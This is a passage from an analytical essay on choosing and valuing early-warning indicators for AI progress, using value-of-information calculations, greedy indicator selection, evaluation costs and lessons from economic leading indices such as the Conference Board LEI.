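Vague predictions have a different problem, which is that they can be hard to judge. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are worth making even when each is unlikely. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human as "mostly false", and adds that uneven capabilities make it hard to judge. A more specific forecast,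 which gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, was simply false.

"Not meaningfully self-improving" is vague in the same way, because people could read METR's report as either confirming or refuting it. Numbers help only if people agree on what the numbers measure. In Newman's slow scenario, AI speeds up the researchers looking for breakthroughs by "only a factor of two". METR's estimate for Anthropic is also about two, but it refers to the company's overall rate of progress. Lifland and colleagues stress that this is a much bigger change than the same gain in employees' productivity.

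Even a precise scenario can be consistent with very different values of an indicator. In the original AI 2027 model, the 80% coding horizon reaches three working weeks by the end of 2026, but in an equally fast trajectory in the forecasters' newer model, it reaches about a year. A measured horizon of two months would be far above the first figure and far below the second.

### Agreeing on likelihoods in advance

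Suppose Ana gives a fast scenario an 80% chance and Ben gives it 20%, with the rest going to a slow scenario. They agree beforehand that the probability of agents still struggling with a mouse and keyboard in a year is 0.3 in the fast scenario and 0.6 in the slow one. If agents do still struggle, the odds of the fast scenario halve for both, so Ana falls to 67% and Ben to 11%. The gap narrows only from 60 points to 56, but after five independent results that each halve the odds, it would be about 10.

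Without that agreement, Ana may decide afterwards that the software was to blame and that the result was slightly more likely in the fast scenario, say 0.6 against 0.5. She then rises to 83% while Ben falls to 11%, which widens the gap between them to 72 points. Neither has broken Bayes' rule, but they assigned different probabilities to the result, and Ana chose hers after seeing it.

Writing the numbers down first also exposes rows for indicators that neither side considers informative. Narayanan and Kapoor told readers in 2025 that disappointment with GPT-5 was not a reason to adopt their view. In effect, they rejected that indicator even though the result seemed to favour them. By the same logic, an impressive new model alone would not count against their view either.

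An advance agreement has to cover how people will judge the result. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic says it may soon meet this threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's report as showing that the company already has. The threshold narrowed the argument to one measurable question, but it didn't specify who decides or the minimum evidence required.

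Cotra thinks the most flexible tool may be a panel whose members make predictions, explain the worldview behind them and later check who was right. She points to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 100 to 200 experts, economists and top forecasters, who predict developments six months, a year and five years ahead. To separate scenarios, such a panel would also need to ask its members how likely each indicator's result is if they are wrong about the future. Members could then average their answers within each camp, which should help for the same reason it helped Mandel and colleagues' analysts. If the two camps' averages still differ widely, the row needs a tighter definition or a different test before anyone collects the data.

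## Dividing a monitoring budget among indicators

An indicator is worth paying for only if someone might act differently after reading it. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from making an observation first. It depends on what the observer can do about the result, unlike expected information measured in bits.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a government can prepare for a target event at a cost of 1, and preparing averts all the harm. If the event happens and the government is unprepared, it loses 8. It puts the chance of the event at 10%, so its expected loss from staying unprepared is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. This is less than the cost of preparing, so without further information it should not prepare. It should prepare once the probability passes 1/8, or 12.5%.

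The *value of perfect information* is what the government would gain by learning the truth before it decides:

value of perfect information = lowest expected cost now − expected cost if the truth comes first.

A government that knew the truth would prepare only in the 10% of cases where the event is coming, at an expected cost of 0.1. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and no indicator can be worth more than that in this decision.

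Real indicators give imperfect information. To value one, the government finds the cheapest action after each possible reading and weights its cost by the probability of that reading:

value of imperfect information = lowest expected cost now − Σ P(reading) × lowest expected cost after that reading.

The indicator from the first section has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It fires 17% of the time. When it fires, the probability of the event rises to 47% and the government prepares. When it is silent, the probability is 2.4% and the government does nothing, but in 2% of all cases the event happens anyway. The expected cost is 0.17 × 1 + 0.02 × 8 = 0.33, so the indicator is worth 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47.

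The government could add a second, independent indicator with the same rates. If only one of the two fires, the probability of the event is 16%, still above the 12.5% threshold, so the government prepares. At least one fires 26.7% of the time, and both miss the event in 0.4% of cases, so the expected cost is 0.267 + 0.004 × 8 = 0.30. The second indicator is worth only 0.03 because it adds about five false alarms for every extra event it catches. A copy of the first indicator would be worth 0 because it would never change the decision.

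### When a second indicator repays its cost

The result changes a great deal with the stakes. Here preparing still costs 1, and only the harm varies:

| Harm if unprepared | Perfect information | First indicator | Adding an independent second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

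With a harm of 2, the government should prepare only if the event is more likely than not, and one alarm doesn't raise the probability that far. With a harm of 50, one silent indicator leaves a 2.4% chance of losing 50, so the government would prepare whether or not the indicator raised an alarm. Silence from two indicators lowers the chance to 0.5%, so the government need not prepare. Redundancy is worth most in this range, where a miss is far worse than preparing but preparing every time is still wasteful. With a harm of 200, the government prepares even after two silences, so neither indicator is worth anything.

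Dependence between the indicators reduces these figures. If the second indicator has a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise responds independently, its value halves, from 0.22 to 0.11 when the harm is 20.

A copy can still be worth buying as a backup. If the harm is again 8 and each indicator gives no reading for 30% of AI models, as happens when an evaluator skips some releases, one indicator is worth 0.7 × 0.47 = 0.33. An exact copy run by someone else raises the chance of having at least one reading to 91%, which adds 0.10. An independent indicator that also misses 30% of models would add 0.11, so nearly all of its value would also come from filling gaps.

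An indicator adds more when it covers a new route to the event. Suppose there are two equally likely routes and the first indicator covers only one. A second indicator on the same route adds less than 0.01, while one of the same quality on the other route adds 0.18.

Evaluators can also save money by running the tests in sequence. With a harm of 8, the government prepares as soon as the first indicator fires, so the second test matters only if the first indicator doesn't fire. With a harm of 5, the government prepares only if both fire, so the second test matters only if the first indicator fires. That happens 17% of the time, so evaluators can skip about five in six runs of the second test.

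### Choosing from many candidates

Comparing every possible set of indicators soon becomes impractical. *Submodularity of the expected information gain in infinite-dimensional linear inverse problems* (2026) gives the example of choosing 20 sensor locations out of 100, which would take on the order of 10²⁰ evaluations. *Greedy selection* repeatedly adds the candidate that brings the largest gain, and takes about 1,800 evaluations.

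Greedy selection works well when the gain from adding an indicator shrinks as the set grows. If F(A) is the value of a set A, the gain from adding candidate *j* is F(A with *j*) − F(A). F is *submodular* if this gain never rises as other indicators are added to A. Coverage has this property because an indicator adds no coverage if the set already covers its domain.

When candidates differ in price, the observer divides each gain by its cost. In this invented example, the budget is 7 and there are eight domains:

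| Candidate | Cost | Domains covered | Gain per unit cost, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test | 1 | 1, 2 | 2 | bought | |
| Mid-size test | 2 | 5, 6, 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | bought |
| Narrow test | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Broad test | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The observer buys the quick test, then the mid-size test, then the narrow test. Together they cover six domains and leave 3 units, which is not enough for the broad test. The best set is the broad, mid-size and narrow tests, which cost exactly 7 units and cover all eight domains.

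Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value if every candidate costs the same, an empty set has no value, adding a member never lowers the value, and the value is submodular (Smola, 2026, *Submodular Benchmark Selection*). *Submodularity of Mutual Information for Multivariate Gaussian Sources with Additive Noise* (2024) gives the exact bound for a set of *k* members as 1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ, which is 75% for two members and 67% for five. Krause and Guestrin, in *Near-Optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible value when selecting observations in general, unless P = NP.

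When indicators have different costs, the guarantee falls by half, to about 32%, and it requires an extra check. Suppose the budget is 10, one indicator costs 1 and gains 2, and another costs 10 and gains 10. An observer who buys by gain per unit cost picks the first and has only 9 left, too little for the second. The check is to compare the greedy set with the best single indicator within the budget and keep whichever is worth more.

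#### Sensors and benchmarks

Much of this theory came from work on where to place physical sensors. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, used temperatures from 54 sensors in a laboratory in Berkeley to estimate how strongly temperatures at different locations correlate. They then asked which few locations would best predict the rest.

A common rule was to put each new sensor where the temperature was most uncertain, given the sensors already in place. This pushes sensors to the edges of the building, where some of the information they could provide is about the space outside the walls. Krause and colleagues instead chose the locations that gave the most information about the places without sensors, and predicted temperatures better with fewer sensors. They also extended the method to find placements that still work when some sensors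 fail.

Smola applied the same ideas to AI benchmarks, using 11 tables of public scores. One rule scores a set by how well each benchmark correlates with its closest match in the set:

F(A) = Σⱼ maxᵢ∈A rᵢⱼ,

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between benchmarks *i* and *j*, with negative values counted as zero. This rule is submodular. It predicted the scores of new models about as well as the best alternative, and it beat each of the rules borrowed from sensor placement in about half to two-thirds of the comparisons.

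The correlation rule has a drawback for early warning, though. Smola describes a benchmark that correlates with no other. The correlation rule skips this benchmark, which predicts only itself, while the rule based on uncertainty selects it early. An observer watching for danger may need that benchmark most, because no other test would show a jump in what it measures. The same caution applies to the five benchmarks from which BenchPress predicts the others. The guarantees also apply only to the formula the observer chose, so a greedy set can be close to optimal for predicting scores and still be poor at giving warnings.

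### Indicators that are useful only together

The value of information often isn't submodular. In the stakes table, with a harm of 50, either indicator alone is worth 0, but the two together are worth 0.53. A greedy observer would see no gain from any single indicator and select none. Krause and Guestrin (2009) warn that greedy selection has no performance guarantee in general, and *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information* says that the method is known to do poorly at maximizing value of information.

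Correlated errors cause the same problem. *A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025) gives an example with three sensors, two of which have related errors, so switching on one makes the other more useful. Similarly, in AI monitoring, checking how much of a benchmark has leaked into training data provides almost no information about a model's ability, and the benchmark score alone may be too high by an unknown amount. An observer with both can correct the score. A greedy search might never select the leak check because it has so little value by itself.

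One remedy is to list each such pair as a single candidate with a combined price. A hundred candidates make only 4,950 pairs, so checking them all is feasible if someone can estimate each pair's joint value. Another is to select indicators using a proxy that does have diminishing returns, such as coverage, and then calculate the value of information for the selected set.

### Conditional trees

The calculations so far take the list of candidate indicators as given. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to produce a better list by asking experts what would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of events that would make an outcome more or less likely, with a probability attached to each branch.

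The researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each, asking for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change the person's estimate. They offered $1,000 for the questions that turned out most valuable. From the answers, they wrote 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction, spent about a minute on each question. The questions that passed this filter then got about 20 minutes each.

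Each forecaster estimated the probability of the event in the question and the probability of extinction if that event happened. The score is the expected information from the previous section, as a percentage of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues call the score a value of information, but it doesn't account for anyone's decision, so a question with a high score may still be useless to a particular government.

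| Event in the question | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, movement or the internet | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI that sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
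| No AI by 2070 is both generally capable and demonstrably aligned with human aims | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI passes a particular Turing test before 2030 (popular on forecasting sites) | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| By 2030, AI buys goods or services by itself on a large scale | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The researchers compared 13 of their questions from the trees with 10 popular AI questions from forecasting sites. By the superforecasters' ratings, nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the researchers' questions scored nine times as high on average (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they scored eleven times as high, but the difference was not statistically significant.

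This is decent evidence that asking for informative questions produces more of them than popularity does, but weak evidence about which questions are best. The 3.55% in the second row depends mostly on one forecaster, who thought the event had a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scores 25%, so the other seven forecasters must have averaged about 0.5%. The same eight people also filtered the questions and later rated them, which probably favoured the tree questions. The filter had also removed the question that eventually came top, which the researchers restored for a follow-up survey.

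Even the direction of a change in risk may be uncertain. Experts in this study thought extinction more likely after AI systems cut people off from essential services. But a serious incident could also reduce the risk by frightening governments into action. When a reader raised this, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It also said that concerned participants in its earlier adversarial collaboration had said escalating incidents would lower their estimate, mostly because of how people would respond.

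McCaslin and colleagues also measured how questions overlap, which a portfolio needs and scores for single questions can't show. Seven superforecasters judged all 16 combinations of yes and no for four leading questions. On average, they estimated that the risk of extinction would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. Each added question doubles the number of combinations, so ten questions would have 1,024. Rating questions individually is also slow. At 20 minutes per question, 75 questions would take eight people 200 hours in total, which is why the researchers needed to filter the questions.

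### What evaluations cost

Running tests on AI models costs money as well as time. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article from April, collects prices for one run of each test:

| Evaluation | What one run includes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent on 50 coding problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent on general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
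| RE-Bench | Seven research engineering tasks, computing hours only | $140 to $840 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent on 75 machine learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | about $40,000 |

Prices vary widely within a test because they depend on the model, its harness and how much text it is allowed to generate. Spending more doesn't reliably buy a better result. On one set of web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 to run succeeded 40% of the time, while one that cost $171 succeeded 42% of the time.

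One run is often not enough to measure reliability. On one agent benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Running everything eight times would raise the cost of the leaderboard to about $320,000 and that of PaperBench to over $75,000.

Evaluators can cut the cost of question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep almost the same ranking of models. For agents, the best method cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 by keeping only tasks with a past success rate of 30% to 70%. For tests in which the agent has to train models, the article finds no general way to reduce the cost. This is a problem for early warning because the tests closest to automated AI research are the hardest to make cheaper.

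Suppose an evaluator has $100,000 a year and expects 20 important new models. Running PaperBench once on each would cost $190,000, so the budget would cover only ten. Running GAIA on all 20 would cost about $57,000 at its top price, leaving enough to run PaperBench on four. As with the cheap sweep of domains described earlier, screening all the models first looks better than testing only ten in depth, provided the screen identifies the right four.

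If preparing costs $1 million and the harm is $8 million, the first indicator is worth up to $470,000 and a second independent one about $31,000. One run of PaperBench could be worth its cost as the second indicator, but eight runs could not. If the harm is $20 million, the second indicator is worth about $220,000 and eight runs would be worth buying. These comparisons assume that PaperBench has the hit and false alarm rates used in the example, but its actual rates are unknown.

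Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that ethics, as well as cost, can rule out a full test. Evaluators can't check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI's help, for example, so they use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions about the process. They also can't test constantly, so developers use early alert thresholds, which give them time to prepare but cause more false alarms.

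### Guessed probabilities, extreme losses and different users

The inputs to this calculation are guesses. A *sensitivity analysis* repeats it with other plausible inputs to show which conclusions still hold. With a harm of 8 and a prior probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%, the first indicator is worth 0.19, 0.47, 0.44 or 0.21. Raising its false alarm rate from 10% to 30% lowers the 0.47 to 0.29. If the indicator costs 0.1, it is worth buying in all these cases. The second indicator is worth 0.03, 0.03, 0.15 or 0.27, so whether to buy it depends on the prior. The analysis doesn't help if every input considered plausible is wrong, for example because all the indicators share an unsuspected fault. The beta-factor model is one way to include such a fault.

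If the harm is extinction, the loss can be set as high as anyone likes, and the last row of the stakes table shows that with a large enough loss the government should always prepare and buy no indicators. Part of the answer is that preparing can mean many different actions. Precautions that sacrifice little make sense whatever the indicators show. Monitoring matters for measures that sacrifice a lot, such as stopping the development of a model, because taking them on a false alarm is a serious loss too. Only the ratio of the two losses affects the decision, so a loss of 100 from the measure against a harm of 800 gives the same decisions as 1 against 8. But if someone insists that the harm is effectively infinite, the loss from any measure is negligible by comparison and the calculation gives no guidance.

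With a *minimum coverage rule*, the observer doesn't have to put a number on the loss. They first buy at least one indicator for every route to a severe harm, then spend the rest of the budget on the indicators with the highest gain per unit cost. In the example with eight domains, a rule that domain 3 must have an indicator would force the observer to buy the broad test, and the remaining 3 units would cover everything else. The rule won't always work so well, since the only indicator for a route may be bad and expensive. McCaslin and colleagues used a similar rule when they filtered their questions. They reserved places for several categories, including questions that either camp found informative and one question drawn at random from the bottom half. The random question, about AI buying goods, ranked almost last with the superforecasters but second among the experts' questions for 2030.

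That difference leads to the last objection, that no portfolio suits everyone. Suppose a sensitive indicator has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 40%, and a cautious one has a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 1%. With the usual 10% prior, a user who faces a harm of 50 gains 0.30 from the sensitive indicator and nothing from the cautious one. A user who faces a harm of 2 gains 0.04 from the cautious indicator and nothing from the sensitive one. One indicator is at least as good as another for *every* user only if the second's readings amount to a noisier version of the first's.

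Users with different stakes can still share the cost of testing. The sensitive and cautious indicators could be one test with two alert levels, so an evaluator could serve both users by running it once and publishing the full results. According to Hugging Face, a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for much the same evaluation, and the next group can't use most of the detailed results.

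## Composite leading indices in economics and how they have performed

Economists have long used composite indices to interpret a set of indicators together, usually to warn of a recession, a broad fall in economic activity that lasts for months. The best-known index for this purpose is the Leading Economic Index for the United States, which The Conference Board, a business research organisation, publishes every month.

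### How economists chose the indicators

Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns drew up the first list of leading indicators in 1938 at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private US nonprofit. They wanted statistics that had tended to turn upwards before the economy as a whole. According to the Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001), the original list included the length of the working week, stock prices and building contracts. It also included truck and inner tube production, because few broad statistics existed. Mitchell and Burns warned that lead times varied too much to rely on a single series.

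Composite leading indices are based on the idea that business decisions follow a similar order in each cycle. Employers cut working hours before they cut jobs, so hours are a *leading* indicator. Employment falls along with the economy, so it is a *coincident* indicator. Long-term unemployment rises later, so it is a *lagging* indicator.

Geoffrey Moore, who led the work at the NBER in later decades, revised the list in 1950 and 1960. He and Julius Shiskin then devised a way of scoring candidates on six criteria:

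- conformity: the series rises and falls with the business cycle
- consistent timing: it turns at a similar point in each cycle
- economic significance: there is an economic reason for that timing
- statistical adequacy: the data come from reliable collection and processing
- smoothness: its monthly movements are not too erratic
- currency: it appears promptly

No series meets all six criteria fully, which is the main argument for combining several. Timing is especially inconsistent. Building permits, for example, turned down 10 to 58 months before the recessions from 1957 to 1990.

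The 1996 list of components was the seventh, and critics suspected that economists kept changing the list to fit the past. Philip Klein, an economist who studied the revisions, replies that nearly all came from better data, and that four of the ten components in 1996 had already appeared in some form in 1938. Barry Beckman, who helped produce the index for the US government for more than two decades, says that revisions corrected the index's shortcomings in earlier cycles, but that nobody can foresee what will be unusual about the next cycle.

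Choosing indicators from many candidates can select some that led past recessions only by chance. If 100 useless series each had an even chance of turning before any given recession, about three would have turned before all of five recessions. Requiring an economic reason for the timing helps to exclude such series, and so does testing them in other countries. Klein reports that similar indicators led the turning points in 13 market economies by an average of 4 to 17 months.

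### How the index works

The Conference Board (2026) lists ten components:

- **Labour:** average weekly hours in manufacturing, and new claims for unemployment insurance (a rise counts against the index)
- **Orders:** manufacturers' new orders for consumer goods and materials, their new orders for non-defence capital goods excluding aircraft, and a new-orders index from the ISM
- **Housing:** building permits for new private homes
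- **Finance:** the S&P 500 share index, the Leading Credit Index, and the gap between the interest rate on ten-year government bonds and the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the central bank steers
- **Consumers:** average expectations for business conditions

The Conference Board's *Updating the Composite Indexes* explains the monthly calculation in four steps. For most components, the first step is a *symmetric percentage change*:

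x = 200 × (this month − last month) / (this month + last month).

An ordinary percentage change gives different sizes for a rise and the fall that reverses it. A move from 100 to 110 is a rise of 10%, but the move back is a fall of 9.1%. The symmetric formula gives +9.5 and −9.5, so the two cancel out. Interest rate gaps and survey indices such as the ISM's enter the composite index as levels instead.

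The second step multiplies each change by a weight, so that jumpy series don't swamp steady ones. If σ is the standard deviation of a component's monthly changes, its weight is

w = (1/σ) / (the sum of 1/σ over all components).

The third step adds up the weighted changes and then adds a small constant that gives the index the same long-run trend as an index of coincident indicators. If the total is *s*, the fourth step calculates the new level:

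new index = old index × (200 + s) / (200 − s).

Here is one month for an invented index with three components. It starts the month at 100.

| Component | Last month | This month | Symmetric change | σ | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours | 41.8 | 41.4 | −0.96 | 0.5 | 0.816 | −0.78 |
| Building permits (thousands) | 1,400 | 1,330 | −5.13 | 5 | 0.082 | −0.42 |
| Share prices | 6,000 | 6,180 | +2.96 | 4 | 0.102 | +0.30 |

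The contributions add up to −0.90. With a trend constant of −0.03, *s* is −0.93 and the index falls to 99.1. Hours fell by less than 1% but moved the index most, because that fall was nearly twice the size of their usual monthly change. The fall in permits was about the size of their usual monthly change.

A component with a small weight can therefore still matter a lot. In 2001 the weight on hours was ten times the weight on permits because permits varied much more. But the weights don't account for correlation between components. Three of the ten concern new orders, so a slump in orders may count three times, which is the redundancy problem described earlier.

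Some of the figures used in the index arrive late. Since 2001 The Conference Board has estimated the missing ones from each series' own past values, and it revises the index when the actual figures are published.

### The recession rule

The index often falls for a month or two without a recession, so analysts look at the "three Ds": how long the fall has lasted (duration), how large it is (depth) and how many components have also fallen (diffusion). A *diffusion index* measures diffusion. Each component counts as 1 if it rose, 0 if it fell and 0.5 if it barely changed, and the average is multiplied by 100. In the invented month, one of the three components rose, so the diffusion index is 33.

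An old rule of thumb used duration alone, treating three monthly falls in a row as a warning of recession. In The Conference Board's data from 1959 to 2000, a period with six recessions, it gave 13 warnings. Four were false, three began seven to nine months before a recession, four began two or three months before one, and two began in the same month as one. Even the warnings that began two or three months ahead were too late to be useful. The rule needs three readings, and each came out about five weeks after the month ended at that time, so the third appeared after the recession had started.

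The better rule combines all three Ds. The Handbook defines a warning as a fall in the index over six months at an annual rate of more than 3.5%, with the six-month diffusion index below 50. In the invented example, if nothing had changed in the previous five months, the annual rate would be −1.8% and there would be no warning. A second month like it would bring the rate to −3.7% and trigger a warning.

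On the same historical data this rule caught all six recessions, with leads of 8, 5, 12, 7, 0 and 1 months, so two of the warnings came when the recession was starting or about to start. It also gave one clear false alarm, in 1966, and two borderline ones. This record is good but short. A rule that caught only 61% of recessions in the long run would still have a 5% chance of catching six out of six.

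The Conference Board defends some of the false alarms on the grounds that growth weakened slightly afterwards, and compares them to a storm warning that ends in a rain shower. The comparison is reasonable, but nobody can measure a false alarm rate without deciding beforehand whether a slowdown counts as a success.

### What the index looked like at the time

The record above was calculated with revised data and a revised set of components. A *real-time evaluation* is stricter because it repeats each past forecast using only the figures available at the time. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) ran such a test in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*. According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim's summary, the index helped to predict industrial production with revised data but not in real time.

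Beckman's experience was similar. He wrote that the US had five recessions from 1968 to 1995, while the government published the index, and that in most cases the index as it then stood gave no clear and timely signal.

The Handbook includes a test by Robert McGuckin, Ataman Ozyildirim and Victor Zarnowitz, who forecast monthly changes in the coincident index. They began with a forecast from that index's own past, then checked whether adding the leading index reduced the error. The table shows average errors over 12 versions of the test, on the Handbook's scale:

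| Information in the forecast | Revised data, 1970–2000 | Real-time data, 1989–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coincident index's own past | 4.09 | 2.64 |
| Plus the leading index, old method | 3.86 | 2.89 |
| Plus the leading index, 2001 method with estimates for missing data | 3.76 | 2.75 |
| Plus the leading index as later completed and revised | 3.59 | 2.55 |

On revised data, the final version of the leading index reduces forecast error by 12%. The version forecasters could have used in real time increases it by 4%, or by 9% with the old method. The three economists trust the longer sample more because the real-time sample contains only one recession, but the longer sample doesn't show how well the index would have worked with the data forecasters had at the time.

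Later evidence is more favorable to the leading index. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) found that it helped forecast industrial production in real time, though a statistical summary of the same ten indicators did slightly better. For the coincident index, which covers more of the economy, simple forecasts from its own past values were not significantly worse than those using the leading index. The journal version, *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), found the leading index useful for forecasts one to six months ahead over 1989 to 2009. It also warns against testing real-time values of the leading index on final values of industrial production, because this hides how well the index predicts.

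Revisions still change the index noticeably. In May 2026, The Conference Board (2026) put the April level at 97.4. In June, after the yearly recalculation, The Conference Board (2026) put the same month at 99.2. The six-month change moved only from −0.7% to −0.6%, so the revision would have had little effect on a rule based on changes, but it would have moved April from below to above a fixed alarm level of, say, 98.

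### Stock and Watson's index and the recession of 1990

In the late 1980s two economists tried to replace the traditional recipe with a statistical model. Stock and Watson (1989), in *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators*, assumed that one hidden quantity, the state of the economy, drives several coincident series at once. In simplified form,

growth of series *i* = its average + γᵢ × growth of the hidden state + its own noise,

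where γᵢ measures how strongly the series responds. Seven leading series then help to forecast the hidden state. Only two of the seven were in the official index, and interest rates proved particularly useful.

A separate index gives the probability of a recession six months ahead. Stock and Watson (1993), in *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, define a recession as growth staying below a threshold for six months in a row, or for seven of nine months, including the first and last of the nine. A computer simulates thousands of possible futures and, among those that fit either a recession or an expansion, calculates the share that fit a recession. A probability is easier to use in a decision than an index level.

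They fitted the model to data up to September 1988 and published its results monthly from May 1989. For over a year its growth forecasts did very well, with errors half as large as in the years used for fitting. But the model failed to predict the sharp economic contraction of October and November 1990.

Stock and Watson traced the index's failure in the 1990 recession to the choice of leading series, after ruling out the model's structure and its definition of a recession. The index relied on financial variables, but monetary policy was not particularly tight in this recession. Stock and Watson explain in *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?* that the immediate cause was a drop in consumer spending after Iraq invaded Kuwait and oil prices jumped.

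A better set of indicators would have been hard to choose in advance. Almost all of the 45 indicators examined did badly in 1990. The few that gave warning, including building permits, consumer expectations, oil prices and share prices, had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s. The useful set changed again in 2001, when it included share prices, unemployment claims and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, according to the same study of that recession.

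This is strong evidence against choosing a portfolio only by its past fit. The model was fitted to about thirty years of monthly data that included several recessions, and it still missed a recession that developed in a less familiar way. Adding more indicators of the usual kinds would not have helped much, since they mostly failed at the same time.

### The warnings of 2022 to 2025, and the economy now

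More recently, the official index also gave a conspicuous false signal of recession. *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* (The Conference Board, 2023) reports that the index had fallen without a break for nearly a year and a half. It fell 3.9% in the six months to February 2023 and 3.8% in the next six, an annual rate of about 7.5%, which is twice the Handbook's threshold. The Conference Board expected a "brief but mild contraction", which did not come.

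The recession didn't come, and in its release for October 2024 The Conference Board (2024) reported that the index had "stopped signalling an impending recession". The rule signalled a recession again in May 2025 (The Conference Board, *US Leading Indicators*, 2025), but output kept growing, at a 4.4% rate in the third quarter of 2025 and by 2.1% over the year.

The warning may have been wrong because the components overlap. In 2023 The Conference Board attributed the index's fall to weak orders, pessimistic consumers, high interest rates and tight credit. High interest rates can cause most of the others, so many components may have been reflecting a single pressure, which the economy withstood. Four of the ten components also concern manufacturing, a small part of the American economy. Neither point proves why the warning was wrong, but both make the components' agreement weaker evidence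 than it seemed.

The diffusion part of the rule has since been useful. Between May and November 2025 the index fell by 1.2%, but The Conference Board (2026) reported a six-month diffusion index of 80, meaning that most components had risen. Weak consumer expectations led the fall. Someone who saw only the composite number would have thought the weakness was general.

The index is roughly flat at the end of 2026. RTTNews' *U.S. Leading Economic Index Unexpectedly Falls In October Amid Fewer Building Permits* (2026) reports that it fell 0.3% in October, when economists had expected no change. Building permits were at their lowest since May 2020. The index was still 0.1% higher than in April, after falling 0.6% in the previous six months, and was far from the threshold for a recession warning.

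The US economy is still expanding. Boursorama's *USA : les indicateurs avancés du Conference Board en repli en octobre* (2026) reports that The Conference Board forecasts growth of 2.3% in 2026 and 2.1% in 2027, with investment contributing more and household demand slowing. In May, the forecast for 2026 was 1.7%. The Conference Board's *US Consumer Confidence Surged in November* (2026) reports that consumer confidence rose 11.4 points in one month, to 103.3.

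### An index that responds to components rising together

The European Central Bank (ECB) has an index with a different purpose and formula. Kremer, Lo Duca and Holló designed it in *CISS* to measure current stress in the financial system. It combines 15 measures, which the ECB's *Composite Indicator Of Systemic Stress* divides equally among five categories: banks and other financial intermediaries, money markets, shares, bonds and foreign exchange.

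The formula comes from portfolio theory, the branch of finance that works out how risky a set of investments is. A portfolio is riskier when its investments tend to lose value together, because gains on some don't make up for losses on others. Similarly, the stress index gives more weight to stress in markets that are moving together. In a simple form,

index = Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ (wᵢsᵢ)(wⱼsⱼ),

where *s* is the stress in a category on a scale from 0 to 1, *w* is the category's weight and ρ is the current correlation between two categories. With five equally weighted categories:

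| Situation | Plain average | Index |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5, perfectly correlated | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All at 0.5, correlations of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| All at 0.5, uncorrelated | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| One at 1, the others at 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The plain average is the same in the first three situations, but the index is five times as high when stresses move together as when they don't. *CISS of death* (Chavleishvili and Kremer, 2025) develops the approach into a general framework for measuring widespread financial distress.

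Danielsson (2017), in *The ECB Systemic Risk Indicator*, criticises the index as a warning tool because it is too low before a crisis and too high afterwards. It peaked in December 2008, when the crisis was already obvious, and was close to its historical low in August 2017. He fears that regulators who relied on it would let banks' capital fall just when it should rise. The index was designed to measure present stress, so a late peak is expected. But his objection is sound for anyone who wants early warning, because a low reading is weak evidence about whether risks are building up.

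### What carries over to AI

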